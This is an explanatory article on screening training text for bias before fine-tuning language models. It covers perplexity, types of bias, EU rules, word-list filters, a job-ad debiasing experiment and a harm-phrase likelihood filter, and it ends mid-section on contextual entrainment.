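# Filtering biased documents out of training text before fine-tuning a language model

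## What is being filtered, and at which stage of training

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Such collections usually contain hateful passages, stereotypes and lopsided coverage of some social groups, which can carry over into what the model writes. Developers can limit this by removing biased documents before a model's first training run or before fine-tuning, which is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen body of text. Filtering before fine-tuning takes less computation. Screening methods range from simple word lists to scoring by a language model. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring each document by the probability that a language model gives to a hateful sentence placed after it.

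### The stages of training

Models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and developers measure the size of training text in tokens. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model predicts each next token in a general corpus. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is already in it. Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes it as further training on a smaller, high-quality set of instructions paired with responses, which adapts the model's general predictive ability to conversation and particular tasks.

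The training stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in an intermediate stage, and 45 billion in post-training, which includes supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that often follows it. Post-training therefore used less than one percent as many tokens as pretraining.

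The intermediate stage has several names. One is continued pretraining, which keeps the next-token objective and changes the text. In *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), for example, the developers trained every parameter of an existing model on another 400 billion tokens of multilingual text. Many developers now call such a phase "midtraining". *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the word has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and more data than post-training.

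Older work on filtering can use "fine-tuning" in a broader sense than newer work does. Ngo and colleagues built their filter mainly for training from scratch, but in one arm of their experiment they trained an existing model for 30,000 further steps on the filtered text and called this "finetuning". In the newer vocabulary it looks more like continued pretraining, because the text was ordinary web documents, with no instructions or responses, and the filtered corpus was only 3.7 percent smaller than the unfiltered one. A result from that arm is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone filters a few thousand instruction examples.

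### Log-likelihood and perplexity

Several of the filters, and most of the tests that researchers run on the resulting models, rest on the probability that a model gives to a piece of text. Suppose a phrase has four tokens, and a model gives them, each in the light of the tokens before it, the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The probability of the whole phrase is the product, 1/256. Products of this kind become tiny very quickly, so researchers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

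log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

This is the log-likelihood, which is −5.55 here, using natural logarithms. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means that the model assigns the text a higher probability.

Each extra token can only lower the sum, which makes long and short phrases hard to compare. Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

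perplexity = exp(−log p(x) / n)

The perplexity in the example is exp(5.55 / 4) ≈ 4, so the model predicts the phrase about as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

The phrase's log-likelihood and perplexity both depend on the text before it. If a document comes first, the model may give each of the phrase's four tokens a probability of 1/2, which raises the log-likelihood to −2.77 and lowers the perplexity to 2. The document has made the phrase more predictable, and the harm-phrase filter uses this shift as its signal.

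### How a model takes up associations

Pretraining lowers a model's perplexity on the corpus, and that objective does not distinguish facts from prejudices. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times as often as "he" does in a corpus, the model that best predicts the corpus will give "she" 90% of the probability it assigns to the two pronouns. This can happen even if none of those sentences is hostile or false.

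Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested whether real models behave this way. They took sentence pairs such as one calling Italy full of lazy people and its twin calling Italy full of diligent people, and measured how often the paired words occur together in samples of each model's own training corpus. Their measure was pointwise mutual information, which is high when two words share a context more often than chance would predict:

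PMI(u, v) = log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v)) ]

They then tested whether the models preferred stereotyped wording more strongly when that wording had a stronger link in the corpus, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They ran the test on OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, two models whose developers released intermediate versions. There was no correlation at the start of training, but from step 2,000 onward it was positive and statistically significant in both models on both benchmarks. In OLMo 2 1B, stereotyped preferences rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, about 6.8 percent of pretraining, around the point where gains on general language tests began to level off. The evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with models learning stereotypes from the same word statistics that make them fluent.

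### Three things called bias

"Bias" in this literature covers several problems, and filtering can address only some of them. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term broadly for unequal treatment of social groups, or unequal outcomes for them, that stems from historical and structural differences in power. Among other harms, it lists toxicity, meaning offensive language that attacks a social group or incites hatred or violence against it, such as a post declaring hatred of an ethnic group. Ngo and colleagues mostly targeted toxicity. The sentences they wrote for their filter concern racism, jingoism and hate speech.

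Text can express a stereotype without being abusive. "Women are bad drivers" contains no slur, so it would pass a filter that looks for slurs. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in linguistics and defines stereotypes as beliefs and expectations about the probable traits and behaviour of a social group. It calls a stereotype explicit when a reader can point to it in a specific passage. Stereotypes and toxicity overlap, since abusive text often contains stereotypes too.

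Representation bias is the unequal presence of social groups across a whole dataset, and no single document has it. Görge and colleagues measure it by counting the words that name each group. With M groups and cᵢ mentions of group i, their score is half the summed distance between each group's actual share and an equal share:

DR = ½ Σᵢ | cᵢ / Σⱼcⱼ − 1/M |

In a corpus with 800 mentions of men and 200 of women, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. An equal split would give 0.5 each, so the score is 0.3. Suppose a filter then removes every page that insults women, and those pages contain 50 of the mentions of women and none of men. The corpus is now less hateful, but the score has risen to 0.34. A filter that successfully removes hate speech can make representation worse because text that attacks a group also mentions it.

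Removing single documents is a reasonable remedy for hateful language and explicitly stated stereotypes, because both appear in particular documents or sentences that can be removed. It cannot supply text about a group that the corpus neglects. Evening out the groups by deletion requires choosing documents by their effect on the totals, for instance by thinning out text about the best-covered group, rather than screening each document for offence. Removing single documents also doesn't work for implicit stereotypes like the nurse example, which show up as patterns of words occurring together. Görge and colleagues class these stereotypes as measurable only across a dataset. Yahia and colleagues linked the same patterns to model preferences, so a filter that screens documents one at a time cannot remove a good part of what a model learns about social groups.

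### Why filter before fine-tuning

Gallegos and colleagues classify techniques for reducing bias by what they act on: the data or prompts, the training procedure, the way a trained model generates text, or the text it has generated. Filtering acts on the data. It takes place after collection and before training, which can be pretraining, continued pretraining or fine-tuning.

Pretraining looks like the better stage for filtering, based on the evidence about where bias comes from. Yahia and colleagues followed OLMo 2 models through all the later stages and saw overall stereotyped preference stay roughly flat. In three model families, they also transplanted internal activations from the pretrained model into its post-trained version, and vice versa. The transplants restored a stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own activations did, so post-training seems to have left the underlying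 representation in place.

Research on other kinds of bias has produced similar results. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) concerns cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists study in people. Its researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on different instruction datasets, and the resulting models clustered more by pretrained model than by instruction dataset. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency to give one answer where many would do, such as naming the monarch whenever someone asks for a random butterfly. They called this bias deep if the same answer kept recurring when they asked the question in other everyday settings, and shallow if it did not. Across 4,442 questions, supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model raised the share with deep biases only from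 9.8 to 10.8 percent, but raised the share with shallow biases from 8.0 to 25.0 percent.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pretraining, which goes somewhat further than their experiments show. They studied ordinary post-training, aimed at making a model helpful, and did not test fine-tuning on text selected to reduce bias. Even ordinary post-training changed the preference for stereotypes about professions, which rose by 14.1 percent in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9 percent in Llama 3.2. The shallow habits that Vo and colleagues found are a different phenomenon, but they also show that fine-tuning data adds biases of its own, some of which a filter at this stage can keep out.

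The main reason for filtering late is that retraining a leading model from scratch can be prohibitively expensive and damaging to the environment. Ngo and colleagues give this as their reason for including the fine-tuning arm. Researchers face the same expense, and according to Görge and colleagues, most recent studies of debiased data test their methods by fine-tuning existing models.

The other reason to filter at the fine-tuning stage is control over the data. A hospital or software firm that adapts a downloaded model can't choose the pretraining data and often can't find out what was in it. It does choose its own fine-tuning text, which may be small enough for staff to check at least partly by hand. Small datasets can also have visible effects. Ngo and colleagues cite work by Solaiman and Dennison, who fine-tuned a model on 80 handwritten question-and-answer pairs reflecting a chosen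 set of values and found that it then produced less text at odds with those values. However, the researchers wrote good examples rather than removing bad ones, and the evidence on whether removal alone lowers a model's bias is less encouraging.

### The measures that researchers use

Six measures recur in the filtering experiments, three for bias or harm and three for general language ability. Maximum toxicity is based on the highest toxicity ratings among a model's sampled outputs. Ngo and colleagues used Perspective API, an automatic rater of online comments, to score 5,000 outputs from each model. CrowS-Pairs consists of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, such as "my mom" or "my dad" having spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability, so 50 percent means no overall lean. BBQ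 tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when answering questions about people from different social groups, including many questions that the accompanying text does not settle.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage when that word depends on the wider context, and papers report either accuracy or perplexity on it. The One Billion Word Benchmark measures perplexity on a fixed set of test sentences. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending of a short passage from four candidates. If a filter has removed useful text along with the harmful text, scores on these benchmarks should get worse.

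### The legal duty in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will soon require the training data for some systems to be examined for bias. This duty applies to "high-risk" systems, which face the Act's heaviest requirements and include tools for sensitive uses such as recruitment, as well as AI built into certain regulated products. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 10*, as of 27 July 2026, these systems' training, validation and testing data must be examined for biases that are likely to harm health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Appropriate measures must then be taken "to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

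The article does not prescribe filtering or any other technique. Filtering documents is one plausible way to mitigate a bias found in the examination. It does not help meet the requirement of representativeness, which concerns the composition of the data as a whole, and it could even make the data less representative, as the example of the 200 mentions shows.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products that Annex I covers. One stated reason is that the technical standards companies would need in order to comply were late. A related provision, the new Article 4a, is already in force. It lets developers process sensitive personal data, under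 strict safeguards, where detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It also covers developers whose systems are not high-risk, but does not require them to look for bias.

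## Choosing low-bias examples with word lists

The simplest way to screen training text is to check it against a list of words. A blocklist removes any document that contains a listed word. A word-list frequency score is the share of a document's words that appear on a list. Developers can rank documents by this score and keep only the lowest, which is called low-bias selection. Blocklists suit words that a developer never wants in the text, such as slurs, while frequency scores suit ordinary words that matter only when a document uses many of them. For example, one use of "competitive" in a job advertisement is harmless, but an advertisement full of such words may discourage women from applying.

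### Blocklists

The best-known blocklist is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", which was used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4 as a collection of English web pages for pretraining. Its developers started from the pages that the public web archive Common Crawl gathered in April 2019. They removed every page containing any word on the list, regardless of the page's length or how often the word appeared.

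Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what this rule removed. They note that the list was originally meant to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It includes slurs, but also "sex" and "porn". They compared C4 with a version that used every filter except the blocklist. That version has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million and 156 billion. The blocklist removed 7.6 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

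Length alone could explain much of this gap. Suppose one word in 10,000 is on the list and listed words appear at random. A 400-word page then has about a 4 percent chance of containing one, and a 5,000-word page has about a 39 percent chance. A blocklist will therefore remove a larger share of long documents than short ones, even if the long ones are no cruder. A frequency score avoids this problem because it divides the number of listed words by the document's length.

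Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 documents that the list had removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed text by and about minorities at higher rates, and it could not catch hateful text that contained none of its words. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web corpora.

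Some later pretraining corpora kept word lists but softened the rule. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) weighted listed words by severity, though it looked for them in each page's web address rather than in its text. It also blocked 4.6 million web domains outright. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) blocked a whole site when the share of its pages containing listed expressions exceeded a hand-set threshold of 0.005. The researchers favoured recall (the share of harmful documents that a filter removes) over precision (the share of removed documents that are harmful), and accepted that many harmless sites would be blocked.

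### A frequency score for job advertisements

Borchers, Gala and colleagues used a frequency score to choose text for fine-tuning in *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements* (2022). They wanted GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to write job ads that would not discourage applicants of either gender. The title refers to one of the model's ads, which opened by asking for a "handsome carpenter".

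The researchers considered jobs with at least 40,000 workers in the UK and at least 1,000 ads on a popular job site. They asked GPT-3 1,000 times per job what gender a worker in that job was, then chose the five most male-leaning jobs, the five most female-leaning and five neutral ones. In January 2022 they collected 85 real ads for each of these 15 jobs, or 1,275 in all.

For each ad, the researchers calculated six frequency scores from existing lists:

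- **Masculine-themed words**, such as "adventurous" and "stubborn". The list has 42 entries and comes from a 2011 study by Gaucher and colleagues, who found that such wording in job ads discouraged women from applying.
- **Feminine-themed words** from the same study, such as "affectionate" and "kind" (40 entries).
- **Superlatives**, because earlier research linked them to differences in how recommendation letters describe men and women.
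- **Gender-laden words**, from a set of 2,311 that earlier researchers had scored for their association with gender.
- **Verbs of power and agency**, such as "dominates".
- **Emotionally strong words**, meaning those with a rating above 0.75 out of 1 for pleasantness, intensity or dominance.

They then reduced the six scores to one with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted combination of measures along which the ads differ most, then the next such combination, and so on. Measures that rise and fall together end up pointing in the same direction. The first two combinations accounted for 28 and 18 percent of the variation among the real ads, so more than half of it lay elsewhere. Four measures pointed in a similar direction, which the researchers interpreted as male bias: masculine-themed words, superlatives, gender-laden words and emotionally strong words. They left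 out the feminine-themed words because the result for those was hard to interpret. The final score is the average of the four frequencies:

bias = (emotional + masculine + gender-laden + superlative) / (4 × number of words)

A hypothetical 250-word ad for an electrician contains 40 emotionally strong words, 4 masculine-themed words, 12 gender-laden words and 4 superlatives. Its score is the total of these counts divided by four times the ad's length, or 60 / (4 × 250) = 0.060. GPT-3's ads averaged 0.059 when the researchers gave it neutral instructions.

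In the example, replacing all four masculine-themed words with neutral ones would lower the score only to 0.056, while replacing ten of the emotionally strong words would lower it to 0.050. Long lists of common words can therefore outweigh the short list most directly linked to women's decisions to apply. A word on several lists counts once for each list. The score also ignores the feminine-themed list, so an ad whose wording discourages men from applying could still pass as low-bias.

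### The three fine-tuning sets

The researchers built three fine-tuning sets from the real ads. The first contained 1,163 ads covering all the jobs, 112 fewer than they collected, and they do not explain the difference. The low-bias set contained the 10 percent of ads for each job with the lowest scores (127 ads), and the high-bias set contained the 10 percent with the highest (125 ads). Selecting within each job matters because a single ranking of all the ads could have filled the low-bias set with ads for only a few jobs. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-3 on each set and had it write 40 ads per job.

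They compared the results with "zero-shot" GPT-3, which had no further training and received only an instruction such as "Write a job ad for a carpenter". They also tried instructions that mentioned fairness or diversity. To measure realism, they trained a classifier to distinguish real ads from GPT-3's and recorded the average probability it assigned to an ad being real. Three people also judged 30 ads from each condition, and the last column gives the share that a majority of them thought a human had written.

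| Ads | Change in bias score | Realism (classifier) | Realism (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot GPT-3 | baseline | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Real ads | −15.4% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3 with fairness or diversity prompts | −1.3% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fine-tuned on all ads | −17.1% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Fine-tuned on the low-bias set | −41.8% | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned on the high-bias set | +9.0% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

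Scores varied widely between prompts. Telling GPT-3 "We are focused on hiring minority groups" lowered the score to 0.046, about 22 percent below the average for neutral prompts and a larger drop than fine-tuning on all ads produced. Asking for an ad without any gender bias gave 0.063, slightly worse than not asking, and neither prompt made the ads look real.

The 41.8 percent drop overstates the effect of selection, because fine-tuning on unselected ads already lowered the score by 17.1 percent, to about the level of real ads. Some of that drop may come from length. The fine-tuned models' ads averaged 260 words, compared with 82 for zero-shot GPT-3, and included details such as salaries and specific duties. The score is divided by the number of words, so adding neutral detail lowers it even if no gendered words are removed. For the same reason, low-bias selection may favour ads with a lot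 of boilerplate.

Comparing the low-bias model with the all-ads model controls for the general effect of fine-tuning on real ads, but the all-ads training set was nine times as large. That difference could change the score, because a model might copy a small set more closely or learn less from it. The researchers therefore used a size-matched control, a model trained on a high-bias set with almost the same number of ads as the low-bias set. These ads came from the same jobs and the same website, but the researchers chose them by the opposite rule. The low-bias and high-bias models' scores differed by 50.8 percentage points, so the choice of ads clearly affected the model's wording.

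This control can't show how much low-bias selection gains over random selection, because the high-bias set was deliberately bad. A third model, trained on 127 randomly chosen ads, would have shown that. The published figures allow a guess. The midpoint between the low-bias and high-bias results is −16.4 percent, close to the −17.1 percent for all ads. A small random set would probably have produced a similar result, which would mean that low-bias selection gained roughly 25 points over random selection.

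### One score for selection and evaluation

A more serious weakness is that Borchers and colleagues used the same score, based on counts of listed words, to select low-scoring ads for training and to evaluate the models trained on them. The drop in listed words shows that a model can learn word frequencies from as few as 127 examples, but not that its ads became fairer in ways the lists fail to capture. For example, none of the lists was designed to detect religious bias, and one fine-tuned model wrote an ad for an engineer "Willing to work as a Christian without compromising your values".

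The researchers acknowledge this double use and call for tests with independent measures. An easy test would be to select examples with some of the lists and evaluate with the others, although the lists overlap too much for the two groups to be fully independent. The researchers also point out that the best measure is who actually applies, but posting fake ads to find out raises ethical problems.

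The score, an average of four counts, may also not measure a single "male bias" in machine-written ads, which were the ones under test. The researchers grouped the four counts because they moved together in real ads, but they did not find the same pattern when they repeated the analysis on zero-shot GPT-3 ads.

### Evidence since 2022

GPT-3 is now several generations old, and no one seems to have directly replicated the experiment. Görge and colleagues cite it as one of the few studies of debiased fine-tuning data to use a second baseline besides the untouched model. Their own fine-tuning tests, on newer models and with different debiasing methods, gave inconsistent results.

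Newer research does support the premise that gendered wording matters, and it now seems to affect models as well as people. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) asked models to judge how well jobs suited different candidates. "Agentic" wording, which stresses traits such as assertiveness and ambition, disadvantaged women, and the text of the ad mattered more than the job title. The gender effect was negligible when the models answered as job seekers stating their own preferences. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), a larger audit of hiring recommendations by mid-sized open models, uses 332,044 real ads from an Indian job portal and also examines which words lead the models to recommend a man or a woman.

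It is less clear whether newer models still overuse masculine wording. Yanni, in *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, applied the Gaucher lexicon to 836 ads written by GPT models and classed 78.5 percent as male-coded and 7.9 percent as female-coded. The study is a student poster, and its male-coded terms include "analytical" and "decisions", which are hard to avoid when describing many office jobs. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models and found no broad difference between men's and women's résumés in the use of agentic words or "communal" words, which stress warmth and cooperation. The findings don't contradict each other, since résumés are not job ads, but they do suggest checking that a list finds meaningful differences in one's own data before using it to select examples.

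### Building a word list

Any word-list score depends heavily on the choice of list. To test how much, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated an earlier study of 178 lists from 18 highly cited papers. They trained word embeddings, which assign similar sets of numbers to words used in similar contexts, and measured how close different lists of words for women were to the word "unpleasantness". The results varied greatly between lists, although every list represented women. The experiment measured distances between embeddings rather than word counts in documents, but a frequency score depends on its list at least as directly.

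The lists also came from varied sources, including psychology papers, crowdworkers, government statistics, dictionaries and the researchers' own judgement. Crowdworkers can build their own stereotypes into a list, and government statistics on names and occupations are often specific to the United States. Van der Togt and colleagues point out that a list isn't safe to reuse unchecked just because it has been published before.

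Görge and colleagues offer a more systematic method. Their lists contain category labels, which are words that refer to a social group or a member of it, such as "grandmother" or "Methodist". A word has to meet six criteria:

| Criterion | Example of a word that fails |
|---|---|
| It refers to a social group or one of its members | "cow" and "bull" in a gender list |
| It is linguistically correct | any misspelling |
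| It belongs to only one group within the attribute | "manager" as a word for men |
| It carries no stereotyped association | "nurse" as a word for women |
| It is not a compound of a label and a neutral word | "male developer", since "male" is already a label |
| It is not a personal name | "Jordan" |

The fourth criterion excludes the kind of word that Borchers and colleagues counted, such as "adventurous", which is associated with a gender but doesn't name one. Counting labels can show how often a text mentions women, but not whether its wording favours men. Repeating the job-ad experiment would require a separate list of associated words, preferably one with evidence that the words affect readers, like the Gaucher list.

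Görge and colleagues build their lists in four steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model receives the criteria with good and bad examples, and proposes words for each group. The researchers ran this 15 times, asking for 300 words each time, and merged the results. Further prompts added plurals and counterparts, such as "groom" for "bride".
2. **Count.** They count how often each word occurs in a body of text, ideally the one they plan to screen.
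3. **Drop.** They delete every word that never occurs.
4. **Validate.** A person checks the most frequent words, or the ones that the model proposed first, against the criteria.

For gender, the researchers compared two models against an existing list with 171 valid pairs. GPT-4.1 produced 80 percent of the list's female words and 84 percent of its male words, while Llama 3.3 70B produced little more than half of each, so they continued with GPT-4.1. Using a model can save a lot of searching, but only 142 of the 324 frequent pairs they took to the validation step passed.

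Ranking by frequency failed for religion because it put vague words such as "community" at the top of the list for Christianity. So for religion and age, the researchers checked the first 100 words the model proposed for each group. The final religion lists ranged from 18 words (Buddhism) to 75 (Islam). They kept only 19 words for middle-aged people, since words like "parent" can apply at almost any adult age.

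Whether a word is ambiguous depends on the attribute. The validator removed "monk" from the Buddhist list because Christianity also has monks, although the researchers' prompt had given it as a good example of a Buddhist label. The word stayed in the gender list, where it is paired with "nun". The validation, done by a single member of the research team, was imperfect. The final Hindu list still contains "chaturvedi", which the paper gives as an example of a removed name.

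### The gender balance score and the length of the list

The main use of these lists is to calculate the Demographic Representation score, the measure of representation bias introduced earlier. Görge and colleagues applied it to Small Heap, a dataset of 50 million tokens from news, Wikipedia and other web pages. They counted 592,243 mentions of men and 235,461 of women. Men's share was 71.6 percent, which is 21.6 percentage points above an equal share, so the score was 0.216. In a version of the dataset that other researchers had edited to use gender-neutral wording, the score was 0.145.

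Scores for different attributes are not directly comparable, because the maximum depends on the number of groups. With M groups it is 1 − 1/M, which gives 0.5 for two genders and 0.8 for five religions. (Görge and colleagues give the maximum as 1/M, which is correct only for two groups. Their own score for religion, 0.41, is above one fifth.)

Görge and colleagues do not adjust the counts for the length of each list. They argue that English has more words for Christians than for Buddhists, and that correcting for this would hide a real imbalance. The unequal lengths also had little effect on the score, which changed by only 0.0083 when they cut all three age lists to the 19 most frequent words.

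To find out how long a list needs to be, the researchers started with the most frequent word for each group and calculated the score, then repeatedly added the next most frequent words and recalculated it. For gender, after about 30 words, each addition changed the score by less than 0.00001. The other attributes showed a similar pattern. A few very common words, such as "he" and "she", account for most of the mentions, so rare words like "abbess" hardly affect the total.

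A score can also stabilize at the wrong value if a list includes common words that usually have nothing to do with anyone's age. The final list for old people includes "ancient", and the one for middle-aged people includes "middle". Adding more rare words would not correct the error, so the 30 or so most frequent words deserve the closest checking, preferably by reading some of the sentences that contain them.

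Longer lists are still useful for finding biased sentences. Görge and colleagues check a sentence for stereotypes only if it contains a listed word, which left 509,658 sentences from Small Heap to check for gender. This method misses a stereotype about women if it uses an unlisted insult, or if one sentence names the group and the next continues with "They are known to be bad drivers."

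## Scoring documents by the likelihood of a harm phrase

A word list misses hostile text that contains none of its words. Ngo and colleagues tried to catch such text by using a language model's predictions instead of counting listed words. They chose a few complete sentences, each stating a view they wanted to remove. They called these sentences "trigger phrases", but "harm phrases" describes them better. If the model gives a harm phrase a relatively high probability straight after a document, the filter treats the document as likely to share the phrase's view and removes it, even if the document contains none of the phrase's words.

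### The algorithm

Ngo and colleagues worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, and applied the filter to a pretraining corpus. The steps would be the same for a fine-tuning set:

1. **Obtain a scoring model.** The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on their whole unfiltered corpus, 366 GB of text from C4 and Cohere's own web scrapes. The text has to be unfiltered, because a model can't predict rhetoric that its training text left out.
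2. **Write the harm phrases.** The researchers used four. One of them is "Antifa is anti-American."
3. **Apply a blocklist.** This removes slurs and explicit content first. The researchers edited an existing list so that words for identities, such as "asian", would not cause a removal.
4. **Append each phrase to the opening of each document.** Document and phrase together take up at most 384 tokens, a limit set by the available memory.
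5. **Compute the harm-phrase likelihood.** This is log p(t | d), the log-probability that the model gives to phrase t after document opening d.
6. **Take the highest score and compare it with the cut-off.** The researchers removed every document whose highest score across the four phrases was above −4.0.

In pseudocode:

```
for each document d that passes the blocklist:
    best = -infinity
    for each harm phrase t:
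        opening = first (384 - length(t)) tokens of d
        score   = log p(t | opening) / length(t)
        best    = max(best, score)
    if best > cut_off: remove d
    otherwise:         keep d
```

Dividing by the phrase's length is an assumption, which the next subsection explains. The pseudocode shortens the document rather than the phrase because cutting the combined text at 384 tokens would delete the phrase from every long document.

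The 384-token limit covers most of a typical C4 page, which has about 430 tokens, but only about the first quarter of a page with 1,400. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a page's opening reflects the rest. For longer documents, a developer could score several excerpts and keep the highest result, though this would take proportionally more compute. In instruction data, the user's request comes first, so a long request could push the response out of the excerpt, and the response is the part that a model mainly learns to imitate.

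Scoring takes one pass through the model for each document and phrase. For four phrases, C4's 365 million documents would need 1.46 billion passes, or up to 561 billion tokens. The scoring model was trained on about 203 billion tokens (48,700 steps of 4,080 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long). Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it, so scoring C4 could take almost as much computation as training the scoring model did. Processing each document's opening once and reusing the stored result for all four phrases would cut the computation to about a quarter. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples needs only 40,000 short passes, which is a negligible amount of computation provided that a suitable scoring model already exists.

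### What a cut-off of −4.0 means

Ngo and colleagues describe the score as a log-likelihood, which normally means the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the phrase. A cut-off of −4.0 is not plausible on that reading, because it corresponds to a probability of e⁻⁴, or about 1.8 percent, for the entire phrase. One of the removed pages, a newspaper's rules for reader comments, scored −3.99 with the Antifa phrase, and no reasonable model would give that exact sentence a 1 in 55 chance of coming next. For a phrase of 14 tokens, a sum of −4.0 would require an average probability of about 75 percent per token. The filter removed 3.7 percent of the corpus, and that much text could hardly have met this standard.

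The cut-off of −4 makes sense as an average log-probability per token. The typical token in a phrase at the cut-off then has a probability of about 1 in 55, which is a perplexity of 55. For comparison, one of the researchers' smaller models, trained on unfiltered text, had a perplexity of 41 on the One Billion Word Benchmark, equivalent to an average of about −3.7. So a harm phrase at the cut-off is slightly harder to predict than an ordinary news sentence, though the comparison is rough because the benchmark figure may be per word. The log-probabilities of an eight-token phrase at the cut-off would add up to −32, a probability of about 1 in 80 trillion. Ngo and colleagues don't say that they averaged, so anyone reproducing the filter should check the range of their own scores before using the same cut-off.

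Even as an average, −4.0 does not carry over to a different scoring model. EleutherAI's technical note *multiple choice normalization* points out that the average depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Two models could give every sentence the same total probability and still produce different averages.

Averaging also doesn't make the scores of short and long phrases comparable. Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, studied multiple-choice tests in which a model's log-probabilities decide the answer. Summing them tended to penalise long answers, but dividing by length often over-corrected and favoured long answers. This is probably because the later words of a long sentence have more context to predict them from. In the longest of the four harm phrases, "Working class citizens are getting their jobs taken away by illegal immigrants", the word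 "away" is easy to predict after "taken", and "immigrants" after "illegal". "Antifa is anti-American" has few such words to raise its average. Since the filter keeps the highest score, the longer phrase may account for more removals just because of its length.

### What the score measures

The score measures how likely the phrase is as a continuation of the document. According to Ngo and colleagues, a high score implies that the document is "expressing similar views" to the phrase, but a document can also make the phrase more likely by sharing its topic or tone, or by belonging to a format in which such sentences are common.

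The newspaper's comment rules show how this happens. The newspaper asks readers to be civil and avoid hateful material, and doesn't mention Antifa. But a page of that kind usually continues with readers' comments, and a blunt political remark is a plausible comment. The researchers list twelve pages that the Antifa phrase removed, and only one of the excerpts mentions Antifa. Another is a list of links to an artist's projects, including a page of "angry, partisan filled rants" (−3.83). In a third, the writer compares taking morals from religion to picking food out of the trash (−3.78). These pages mostly share an argumentative or informal online style.

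Repeated words can also raise the score. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a related sentence, an unrelated sentence or a single random word before factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside. Words from the added text became more probable as answers, even random ones like "Promotion". Their probabilities were typically between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 without the added text, and could rise 10- to 100-fold with it. The effect appeared in all five models tested, including GPT-2 XL, which is about the same size as Ngo and colleagues' scorer.

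In an eight-token harm phrase, a tenfold rise in the probability of one token adds 0.29 to the average log-probability (ln 10 / 8), and a hundredfold rise adds 0.58. The twelve listed pages all scored between −3.99 and −3.64, so one word shared with the phrase could determine whether a similar page is kept or removed. The effect may be weaker in a filter, where the word can appear hundreds of tokens before the phrase.

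Evidence on whole sentences raises more concern about the method. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much a sentence's average log-probability per token changes when other text comes before it. One part of the experiment used questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, with a supporting and an opposing statement for each. When the prompt contained a supporting statement, the average log-probability of the matching opposing statement also rose, by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 per token in the smallest models and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. The increase was much larger for an exact repeat of the statement in the prompt, between 3.35 and 3.91 per token in the Qwen3 models.

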